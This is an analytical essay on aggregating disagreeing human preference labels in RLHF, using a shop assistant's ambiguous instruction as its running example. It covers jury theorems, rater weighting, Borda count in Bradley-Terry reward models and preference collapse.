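Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't express anything the rater actually thinks, though these explanations all assume they do. They looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two datasets that use 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are. One PRISM rater saw an assistant answer "Hello" with the same offer of help three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that meant the same thing, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

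The researchers sorted 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that 25 were *non-attitudes*, meaning the rater had no real opinion, and 14 were *constructed preferences*, meaning the rater had formed an opinion on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. In one case of constructed preference, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that such an answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. The shop's hedged response could easily lead to the same inconsistency.

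Removing the least consistent raters from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Raters who were more consistent than the median scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other raters did. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift that filtering produces, but the analysis compares two groups of raters. The less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores, which is evidence against the idea that careless labels cancel out.

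Part of that lean could be an artifact of the measure. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so harsh raters tend to look more reliable than moderate ones. Removing inconsistent raters would then favor harsh verdicts even if the moderate raters had thought just as carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

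A similar filter could change which reading of the shop's instruction wins. Raters who are drawn to both readings may choose L one day and P the next. If a developer removes them, the label depends on the consistent raters who remain, and no study has tested whether most of those raters favor the literal reading or the purposive one.

Other studies differ on how much weight to give such instability. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that judgments can vary with a rater's state and working conditions, whereas most earlier work treats the sources of variation as fairly stable. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded raters' reading with a mouse-tracking interface and found no association between reading less of a response and disagreeing more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of responses about mental health, the experts'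 disagreements followed their different clinical philosophies. These experts, whose principled views conflicted, are probably the better comparison for someone who believes an assistant should keep to its operator's words.

### The reading behind each label

No public preference dataset appears to tag its labels as literal or purposive. The best available clues are the short reasons that some raters write for their choices. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues sorted these reasons by keyword and found that about half concerned correctness, half coherence and almost a third length. Their keyword list puts "instruction" and "useful" in the same category, helpfulness. A rater who chose L because it followed the instruction and one who chose P because it was useful to the customer would therefore be counted together.

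For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had a language model check raters' written reasons against a list of 24 further factors. The list separates beliefs and preferences that a prompt states from those it only implies, which is close to the distinction needed here. But these factors concern whether a response matches the user's opinions, not what an instruction requires. Researchers could recode the same reasons by which reading each rater took, at least where the rater made it clear.

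Annotation guidelines make it harder to tell why raters disagree, because they push raters toward particular readings. HelpSteer2's guidelines favor the spirit of a prompt, yet one of their worked examples rewards close attention to the wording. For a prompt about whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, "Yes or No?", the answer "No" gets full marks for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" loses a point, although Wang and colleagues rate both as completely correct. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, raters should generally prefer the response that addresses the uncertainty when a question is ambiguous. A vote for a hedged response in that dataset may therefore reflect NVIDIA's policy more than the rater's own view. By contrast, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 people in five countries to follow their own opinions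 instead of a rubric.

Research on natural language inference, in which raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, comes closer to the distinction. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes how some raters accept a conclusion that adds a small, plausible detail, while others reject it because the text doesn't state the detail. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes a profile for imitating one strict rater's judgments. According to the profile, the rater relies on explicit content and avoids assuming intent. Some people may bring the same habit to instructions, but deciding what a sentence implies is a different task from deciding what a shop would want.

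A developer could collect the missing information by asking raters what they thought the instruction required, then asking them to choose again, this time assuming that the shop welcomes cooking questions. Raters who switch from L to P had lacked information about the shop's purpose. Those who still choose L are holding the assistant to the instruction's literal wording, and more context is unlikely to change their votes.

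## When majority voting recovers what the instruction's author meant

When raters disagree about what an instruction requires, some of them may be mistaken. The owner of the kitchenware shop wrote "Only answer questions about our products" for a reason, and could say whether cooking questions are welcome. A rater who guesses that the owner would want the rice question answered is therefore right or wrong about a fact. Majority voting works best in this situation because it can cancel out individual mistakes but can only override differences in taste.

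The owner may never have thought about cooking questions, but there can still be a fact about what they would say if someone asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a survey of the mathematics of voting on facts, requires only that the right answer not depend on who votes or how. It also warns that an ambiguous question makes the standard of correctness ambiguous. Asking raters which response is "better" is ambiguous, since one rater may take it to mean better for the shop and another better for the customer. "Would the owner want the assistant to answer this?" is much closer to a question of fact.

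### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose *n* raters, an odd number, vote independently, and each has the same probability *p* of identifying what the owner meant. The probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every *k* greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises toward 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls toward 0.

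| Number of raters | Majority right if each rater is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A larger majority is also more likely to have chosen the reading that the instruction's author meant. If both readings were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favor of the majority's reading are p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the winning margin, where p is each rater's chance of being right. With five raters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority's reading is 60% likely to be correct after a 3 to 2 vote and 88% likely after a 5 to 0 vote. A label that records only the majority's choice omits this difference.

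Whether raters are right more than half the time depends on what the operator meant. Suppose raters read the shop's instruction literally 65% of the time, as Engelmann and colleagues' participants did when a behavior broke only the wording of a rule. A majority vote among five raters would then be right 76% of the time if the shop meant its words literally. If the shop would welcome cooking questions, the same vote would be right only 24% of the time, and a vote among 25 raters only 6%.

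Now suppose that 70% of operators mean such instructions literally. Each rater is then right 56% of the time overall, which seems to satisfy Condorcet's condition, but the majority's accuracy can never rise above 70%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more realistic version of the theorem, in which larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which the circumstances favor the right answer, plus half of those in which they favor neither answer. With a large enough group, the other 30% of operators would almost always get the wrong reading. Guidelines that tell raters to follow the spirit of an instruction would help those operators but hurt the ones who meant exactly what they wrote.

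An operator's real intention may also be more specific than either reading. The owner might want the assistant to explain how to use the pans but never to give recipes. With three or more possible readings, raters don't need to be right more than half the time. If they vote independently and choose the correct reading more often than any single wrong one, the most popular reading in a large enough group will almost certainly be correct. Raters who choose the correct reading 40% of the time and each of two wrong readings 30% of the time meet this condition. The developer must include the correct reading among the options.

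Another defense of voting doesn't depend on what the operator meant. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, suggest that where no correct choice exists, "correct" can mean whatever an infinitely large group would choose by majority. A vote among a few raters then estimates the opinion of all possible raters. That may be a reasonable aim for questions of taste, but a shop that wrote an instruction for its own assistant has a better claim than raters in general to decide what the instruction means.

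### Giving better raters more weight

When raters differ in ability, counting their votes equally wastes information. Shapley and Grofman show that if raters vote independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate rule gives each rater the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is the logarithm of that rater's odds of being right. Each independent vote multiplies the odds in favor of an answer by p/(1 − p), so the logarithms add up. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If the first says the shop would welcome the rice question and two of the second kind say it wouldn't, the odds are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, that the first rater is right. It would take six such raters to outvote the better one. A rater who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight,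 because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

Shapley and Grofman describe a group of five in which two people are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. An ordinary majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than relying on either of the best two alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. In effect, the best two decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

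Developers rarely know how accurate their raters are, which Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Condorcet*, identify as the main obstacle to optimal voting. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the classic solution in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, where they estimated the error rates of people compiling patient records when the true answers were unknown. Their procedure can start by treating the majority answer on each item as true. It then estimates how often each rater disagrees with those answers, uses these error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

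The model estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can correct for a rater's bias. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) works through a case with three raters that applies easily to the shop. Suppose operators mean 20% of such instructions literally and 80% purposively. The first two raters say "literal" and the third says "purposive". The table gives each rater's known habits.

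| Rater | Says "literal" when the operator meant the words | Says "literal" when the operator meant the purpose | Vote on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Literal |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Literal |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Purposive |

The relative probability of the literal reading is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975. For the purposive reading it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768. The literal reading won the vote two to one but has only an 11% chance of being right. A rater who said "literal" 90% of the time regardless of what the operator meant would not affect the result.

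These calculations depend on error rates that the model has to estimate from agreement among raters, so it can underrate a minority that is right. Suppose ten raters judge 100 cases, and an instruction's words and purpose conflict in 30 of them. Seven raters always follow the words and three always follow the purpose. The model would estimate that the seven are always right and the three are right 70% of the time. If every operator meant the purpose, the three would actually be right every time and the seven only 70% of the time. Weighting votes by the model's estimates would then make the wrong verdicts look more certain.

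Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the method cannot separate truth from falsehood if too many raters always give the wrong answer, though they saw no sign of this in their own data on word meanings. The deeper problem, which Xu and Jurgens (2026) explain in *Beyond Consensus*, is that the model assumes one true label for each item and treats every departure from it as a rater's error. That assumption is fair when raters disagree about what one shop's owner meant, but not when they disagree about whether an assistant should follow the owner's words or wishes if the two differ.

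A developer could ask some operators what they meant and test raters against their answers, instead of estimating raters' reliability from how often they agree with each other. This takes a fair number of test cases. A rater who gets 80 out of 100 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 71% to 87%, and a rater at 87% would get about twice the weight of one at 71%. The test cases would also have to include instructions whose words and purpose conflict, since literal and purposive raters give the same answers on the rest.

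### Raters who make the same mistake

Suppose the owner added the instruction after a customer followed the assistant's cooking advice and got burned. No rater knows this, and most sensibly guess that the owner would welcome the rice question. They never see each other's votes, but they are wrong for the same reason. A hundred more raters with the same information would make the same mistake, while one sentence from the owner would correct nearly all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, secret ballots stop voters from influencing one another but don't make their votes statistically independent, because shared evidence and assumptions still push them in the same direction. Shared guidelines can have this effect, and so can paying raters to agree, if the payment draws them toward the literal wording as it did the players in Hannikainen's game.

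AI judges show how much independence a group can lose in this way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label sentence pairs by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A label counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. To measure independence, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

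effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The majority of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. In a simulation where judges with the same error rates voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. For six of the judges, removing that judge alone made the panel more accurate.

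Counting departures from a human majority as errors is questionable on items where people disagree, since the models may share a different but reasonable interpretation. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the result, because the nine judges still provided only about 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The same panel also did a task closer to a rater's work, choosing the better of two AI responses when the right answer was predetermined. It was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and 99.5% predicted for independent judges, and it provided about two effective votes.

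Kohli also tested whether a better voting method could make up for the lost independence. On the main dataset, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, measured against the right answers, reached only 72.2%. On one of the other datasets, Dawid and Skene's method beat the majority by less than a percentage point.

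Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more similar among accurate models and among those that share a developer or architecture. In Kohli's panel, however, models from the same family were only slightly more alike than the rest, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies.

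Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that even different kinds of AI judge can make the same errors. They compared three language models with Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Jev and all three language models also gave lower average scores than people did on six of seven sets of graded ratings. The researchers suggest that rating conventions missing from the written criteria could produce this pattern. An AI judge that sees the shop's instruction but knows nothing else about the business is likely to have a similar problem.

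Human raters are probably more independent. Kohli estimates, from random draws of the 100 labels on each item, that ten human raters would provide four to six effective votes. A team that one contractor recruited and trained together might provide fewer. Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs whose members tend to err together, finding the best rule within each bloc, and weighting the blocs by their accuracy. A developer could treat a contractor's team or a set of similar AI models as one bloc. This would stop the largest bloc from winning just because it has the most members, but it can't supply information that no bloc has.

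### Voting on the response or on the reasons for it

A vote can also go wrong when a choice depends on several judgments. Response P, which gives the cooking advice, is right only if the shop would welcome the question and the advice is accurate. Suppose each of three raters chooses P if they think both conditions hold and L, the refusal, if they don't.

| Rater | Would the shop welcome the question? | Is the advice in P accurate? | Choice |
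|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | P |
| 2 | Yes | No | L |
| 3 | No | Yes | L |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | L |

The first and second raters read the instruction for its purpose, while the third reads it literally. When the raters vote on the responses, L wins two to one. When they vote separately on the reading and on accuracy, they decide, each time by two to one, that the shop would welcome the question and that the advice is good. Together, those two conclusions imply P. Each rater is consistent, but the group rejects P even though it accepts both conclusions that justify it.

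List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges. One majority may find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant's conduct would breach it, while only a minority finds both. List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgments, treat all voters alike, decide every question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone, and always produce complete and consistent collective judgments.

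Each way around the theorem gives up one of these requirements, and developers already use some of these workarounds. Requiring more than a simple majority gives up completeness. With three linked questions, a threshold above two-thirds guarantees that the group's judgments are consistent. None of the two-to-one votes in the table would pass, so the developer would drop the pair, much as NVIDIA's filters drop contested items. Guidelines that bring raters' views closer together narrow the range of judgments the procedure has to handle. Letting the shop's owner settle the reading gives up equal treatment of voters, which seems reasonable when one person wrote the instruction.

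A developer could also take a majority vote on each of the raters' reasons and let the results determine the response. Whether this is more accurate depends on what raters are good at judging. Suppose each of three raters has a 70% chance of reading the instruction correctly and an 80% chance of judging correctly whether the advice is accurate, with independent errors. If P is the right response, separate votes lead to it 70% of the time and a direct vote on the responses only 59% of the time. If the shop meant its instruction literally and the advice is accurate, L is the right response, and separate votes lead to it 81% of the time and a direct vote 85%. The direct vote favors refusal because a rater votes for L after either reading the instruction literally or judging the advice inaccurate. Ordinary preference data records only the direct vote, so it may make raters look more literal than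 they are.

That calculation assumes that raters judge the reading and the accuracy separately, which they may not do. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise can be another's conclusion. A rater might see that the rice advice would obviously help the customer and infer that the shop wanted the assistant to give it. The rater's vote on the reading would then partly reflect their opinion of the response. Asking raters about the reading before showing them the responses would reduce this risk.

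Pitis and colleagues give a mathematical reason to collect the reading separately. Let Δ be the true difference in usefulness between two responses, let *c* be what the operator meant, and mark a reward model's estimates with a hat. The model's error then has an upper limit:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error the model would make under the correct reading, and the second is the extra error from inferring the wrong one. Suppose P is truly 2 points better than L for a shop that welcomes cooking questions. A model that estimates the gap at 1.5 points under that reading is off by half a point. If it instead infers the literal reading and scores P 1 point below L, it is off by 3 points, and 2.5 of those come from the wrong reading. A developer who knew this could ask operators what their instructions mean instead of collecting more comparisons.

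Even a perfectly accurate vote on what the instruction means would leave open what the assistant should do. If the votes make it 60% likely that the shop welcomes cooking questions, the assistant could answer the customer, mention both possibilities or ask which one the shop meant. The best choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for the shop and the customer, which the vote doesn't measure.

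## Which response each aggregation rule favors when readings conflict

A reward model has to give every response a score, so training turns disagreement about what an instruction means into a ranking of responses. Suppose 60% of raters read the shop's instruction purposively and 40% read it literally. Purposive raters value P at 1 and L at 0, and literal raters value L at 1 and P at 0. Both groups value the middle response, M, at *h*, a number between 0 and 1. A good hedged response might have an *h* of 0.8 and a vague compromise an *h* of 0.3, though nobody has measured these values for real raters.

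### The voting rule inside the Bradley-Terry model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by *Borda count*, an old voting rule, when raters' choices depend on hidden context, such as which reading each rater took. A response's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it, averaged over all the responses it could be compared with. The table leaves out each response's comparison with itself, which doesn't affect the order.

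| Response | Share preferring it to P | Share preferring it to M | Share preferring it to L | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| M | 40% | – | 60% | 0.5 |
| L | 40% | 40% | – | 0.4 |

P wins, and M comes second whatever the value of *h*.

The proof rests on a property of the best-fitting scores. When training has made the recorded choices as probable as possible, each response's predicted win rates add up to its actual ones:

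Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summed over every other response *c*,

where p(a, c) is the share of raters who prefer *a* to *c*. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, so it must also have a higher actual total, which is its Borda score multiplied by the number of rivals. In the shop's case the scores come out at about +0.27 for P, 0 for M and −0.27 for L. The model then predicts that 57% of raters prefer P to M and 63% prefer P to L. The true figure is 60% in both cases, but no set of three scores can reproduce that, because a single scale that places M between P and L must make the gap from P to L the widest.

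The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of responses drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models are less flexible because the same network has to score every response to every prompt. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward model cannot in general reproduce Borda count if it must score each response as a weighted sum of the response's features. The theorem is therefore best read as describing what training aims at.

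### What a ranking leaves out

The most natural alternative to Borda count is to choose the response with the highest average utility. P is worth 1 to 60% of raters and 0 to the rest, so its average is 0.6. L's average is 0.4 and M's is *h*, so M is the best response if *h* exceeds 0.6. The same calculation applies if 60% is the probability that the shop would welcome cooking questions, rather than the share of raters who think so. Pitis and colleagues recommend averaging over possible intents this way, and argue that Borda count may serve some groups of users poorly.

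Borda count ignores *h* because it replaces each rater's utility for a response with the response's position in that rater's ranking. M is in the middle of both camps' rankings whether they find it nearly perfect or barely tolerable. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this drawback using a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A minority needs that information badly. Borda count favors leaving it out, while average utility favors including it. The researchers also warn that a rule that gives full weight to intense preferences can let the most extreme raters decide.

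No training method could solve this using the same data. If *h* is 0.3, P has the highest average utility, and if *h* is 0.9, M does. Raters who always choose the response they value more would vote the same way in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result with two responses. Suppose half the raters value the second response 3 points above the first and half value it 1 point below. Now suppose half value it 1 point above and half 3 points below. The votes split evenly both times, but the response with the higher average changes. Any method that uses only the votes must give the same answer in both situations, so it will be wrong in at least one.

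Numerical ratings can supply the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to raters' utilities by least-squares regression learns the average utility of each response, even without access to the hidden context. A developer who asked raters to score L, P and M from 0 to 100 could estimate *h* directly. But the estimate would only be as good as the scores, and some raters in PRISM scored identical replies very differently. Raters may also use the scale differently, so that one rater's 70 expresses the same satisfaction as another's 90.

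A developer might instead choose the response that is best for whichever camp ends up worse off. Under P the literal camp gets 0, and under L the purposive camp gets 0. Under M both get *h*, so this rule chooses M for any *h* above 0. It requires less information than average utility. The developer needs to know which camp each vote came from and that both camps prefer M to the other camp's favorite, but not by how much. But the rule ignores the size of the camps. If only one rater in a thousand read the instruction literally, it would still choose M, even with an *h* of 0.1, and the other 999 would lose most of what they wanted.

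The response that the worst-off rule favors also depends on whether the assistant may vary its replies. If it chose randomly between P and L, giving each half the time, each camp would get 0.5 on average, which is better than the compromise M whenever *h* is below 0.5. This may be fair to the camps over many conversations, but a shop would probably consider its assistant broken if it answered one customer's cooking question and refused the next customer's identical one. Researchers have tried training assistants to protect the worst-off group, though mostly on disagreements about taste and values.

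### How the pool of responses changes the winner

M loses the Borda count when raters compare only P, M and L, but wins when they also compare D, the clumsy response about the pan's width. Both camps rank D third, below M and above the other camp's favorite. Every rater therefore prefers M to D, but only the purposive 60% prefer P to D. Adding D raises M's Borda score to 0.67 and leaves P's at 0.6.

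D has this effect because of its place in the rankings, and other additions to the pool have different effects.

| Responses that raters compare | P | M | L | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, M and L | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | P |
| The same plus D | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | M |
| The same three plus a garbled reply that both camps rank last | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.60 | P |
| The same three plus a slightly worse version of P | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.40 | P |
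| The same three plus two slightly worse versions of L | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 | L |

In the last row, the minority's reading wins. All raters prefer L to its two worse versions, perhaps because these contain typos, and those wins raise L's average. Adding the worse versions doesn't raise P's average, because literal raters prefer even a badly written refusal to P. A developer who collects comparisons from a model that usually refuses would unintentionally create roughly this pool.

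D could also be a second hedged response with a small flaw, and it would help M in the same way. With one such response in the pool, M beats P if the purposive majority is below two-thirds. With three, M beats P if that majority is below 80%. A pool with many hedged responses of varying quality therefore favors the best of them, even if *h* is only 0.1 and M satisfies hardly anyone.

Published examples of Borda count show the same tendency. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. A majority ranks blue first, so blue would beat either other color in a head-to-head vote, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. Green corresponds to D here. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case in which the Borda winner has neither majority support nor the highest average utility.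 The first response is worth 10 to 60% of raters and 0 to the rest, the second is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. Their average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. The first response beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but the second wins the Borda count because it beats the third by 90 to 10.

The result depends on how often each response is compared as well as on which responses are available. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a version of Borda count that weights each rival by its frequency, so comparing a response often has the same effect as adding copies of it. Suppose the developer samples responses from a starting model that writes P and L equally often and M very rarely. By this weighted count, M overtakes P once D makes up more than about 11% of the samples. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes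 the related point that the learned rewards depend on which comparisons the dataset includes, using an example in which raters' preferences form a cycle.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. With D in the pool, purposive raters could make P win by pretending to prefer D to M. M's score would fall to 0.47 and D's would rise to 0.53, leaving P ahead at 0.6. Contractors who judge isolated pairs seldom know enough to do this. Users who want to change how an assistant behaves might find it easier, since they can see its usual replies and discuss them with each other.

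### When noise reveals how much raters care

So far each rater has always chosen the response they value more. Real raters are less consistent, and some kinds of inconsistency are useful. Suppose a rater prefers response *a* to response *b* with probability

σ(s · (u(a) − u(b))),

where *u* is the rater's utility and *s* measures how decisive raters are. This applies the Bradley-Terry formula to each rater separately, whereas the reward model applies it to everyone at once. When *s* is small, the probability is close to 1/2 + s(u(a) − u(b))/4, which rises in a straight line with the difference in utility. Averaging over raters then gives a win rate that depends on the difference in *average* utility, so the Borda ranking approaches the ranking by average utility.

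The table applies this to P, M and L with *h* at 0.7, which makes M the best response on average.

| Decisiveness *s* | Purposive rater prefers P to L | Purposive rater prefers P to M | Borda score of P | Borda score of M | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 57% | 0.51 | 0.55 | M |
| 5 | 99% | 82% | 0.55 | 0.58 | M |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 0.59 | 0.52 | P |
| No noise | 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.50 | P |

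The winner changes at an *s* of about 6. M can win even when raters are confused about only some comparisons. At *s* = 5, purposive raters almost never choose the refusal over the cooking advice, but they choose M over P nearly a fifth of the time because they like both. Literal raters almost never choose P over M. This difference leads the reward model to rate M as a good compromise.

To change the Borda order, the noise must depend on how close the responses are. If raters choose the wrong response 10% of the time regardless of what they are comparing, every win rate moves toward 50% by the same proportion and the Borda order stays the same. The non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues found would have roughly this effect. The weak evidence behind many of Engelmann and colleagues' verdicts is a more promising source of noise that depends on closeness, since people who are torn between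 two readings might also accept either response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify another case in which Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by average utility, which is when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each response independently. Variation in raters' mood might come close to this, but a split over an instruction does not, because a rater's reading moves P and L by a full point each in opposite directions and leaves M unchanged. Conflicts between literal and purposive readings are therefore among the cases where a developer has least reason to assume that the reward model's ranking matches average utility.

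### Averaged labels and majority labels

Training on every individual label is equivalent to training on averaged labels, if the averaged label is the share of raters who prefer a response and each pair has the same number of votes. With 60 votes for P over L and 40 against, and *d* as the gap between their scores, the average loss per vote is

−[0.6 · log σ(d) + 0.4 · log σ(−d)],

which is also the loss for a single label of 0.6. Either way the scores settle at +0.27, 0 and −0.27. Using one randomly chosen rater for each pair leads to the same scores on average, provided the developer has enough similar pairs for the 60/40 split to show up across them. This equivalence doesn't extend to NVIDIA's filtered and rounded HelpSteer2-Preference labels.

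Majority labels produce very different scores. They turn the 60% preferences for P over M, P over L, and M over L into 100% preferences. Widening the gaps between scores always fits such labels better, so without a penalty the scores never settle on final values. Siththaranjan and colleagues guarantee a solution by adding a standard penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. The table shows P's score as λ shrinks, calculated from the balance condition in their proof. M's score is always 0, and L's is the negative of P's.

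| Penalty λ | P's score with averaged labels | P's score with majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 3.39 |
| 0.001 | 0.27 | 5.25 |

The averaged labels almost entirely determine the first column of scores, while the second column depends on a technical setting unrelated to the raters. Developers often limit the gaps between scores by stopping training early or relying on similar prompts with different labels, but neither method makes the gaps reflect how large the majority was on this prompt.

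Majority labels also change which response wins. With D in the pool, averaged labels favor M, but majority labels give P the top score because the majority prefers it to every other response. P would also beat L and any number of inferior versions of L. Majority voting therefore lets the larger camp's favorite win regardless of which other responses are in the pool, but it rules out M even when *h* is 0.99.

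This helps explain why two papers seem to disagree about whether RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency, the principle that the ranking should agree with the majority on each pair whenever those majorities fit together in one order. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* finds that RLHF can violate the principle even when raters compare all pairs equally often. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that RLHF satisfies it under mild conditions. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) identifies the key condition as having a single evaluator label each comparison. Each pair then has an outright winner, as it does with majority labels, and training can reproduce a consistent set of winners. But each winner is one rater's choice and may not match the majority's. If that rater is among the 40% who read the instruction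 literally, the recorded winner is L.

### How optimization turns a small lead into a commitment

When a reward model slightly favors P, how often the assistant writes P also depends on the starting model's probabilities. Ideally, training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results, where r is the response's reward score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table assumes equal starting probabilities and averaged labels. The last two columns include D in both the comparisons and the assistant's possible replies, which gives scores of about +0.54 for M, +0.32 for P, −0.32 for L and −0.54 for D.

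| β | P, without D | M, without D | L, without D | P, with D | M, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7% | 32.5% | 24.8% | 31.2% | 38.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 30.3% | 17.6% | 33.2% | 51.4% |
| 0.1 | 93.4% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 89.8% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% | 1.3% | 98.7% |

With a strong penalty, the assistant varies its replies in proportions that loosely follow the raters' preferences. With a weak penalty, it nearly always gives the top-scoring response. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which training without any penalty always selects the Borda winner. Optimization can therefore lead to either commitment or hedging, depending on which response scores highest. If P leads, the assistant commits to the purposive reading. If M leads, it gives a middle response almost every time, even to customers of shops whose owners would have preferred P or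 L.

Majority labels can have a similar effect to a weak penalty. With λ at 0.01, they put P 3.39 points ahead of M, so P gets about 97% of replies even at β = 1. A developer could compensate by raising β, since only the ratio of scores to β matters. But β is the same for every prompt, so raising it enough to restore the split on this prompt would also make the assistant less reliable on prompts where raters really were unanimous.

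Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the near-disappearance of a minority's preferred response *preference collapse*. In their simplest case, 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. An accurate reward model scores the first slightly higher, and maximizing that score without a penalty makes the assistant produce the first response every time. They show that a small penalty weight β has a similar effect, but they emphasize the starting model more, since it can cause collapse even when β is 1.

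At β = 1, the trained assistant's odds between two responses are the starting odds multiplied by the odds in the raters' preferences. Suppose the starting model is nine times as likely to write L as P, and raters prefer P by 60 to 40. The new odds of P to L are 0.1 × 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.4, or 1 to 6, so the assistant would choose P over L only 14% of the time, although most raters prefer P. If the starting model never writes one of the responses, the trained assistant won't write it either, whatever its score.

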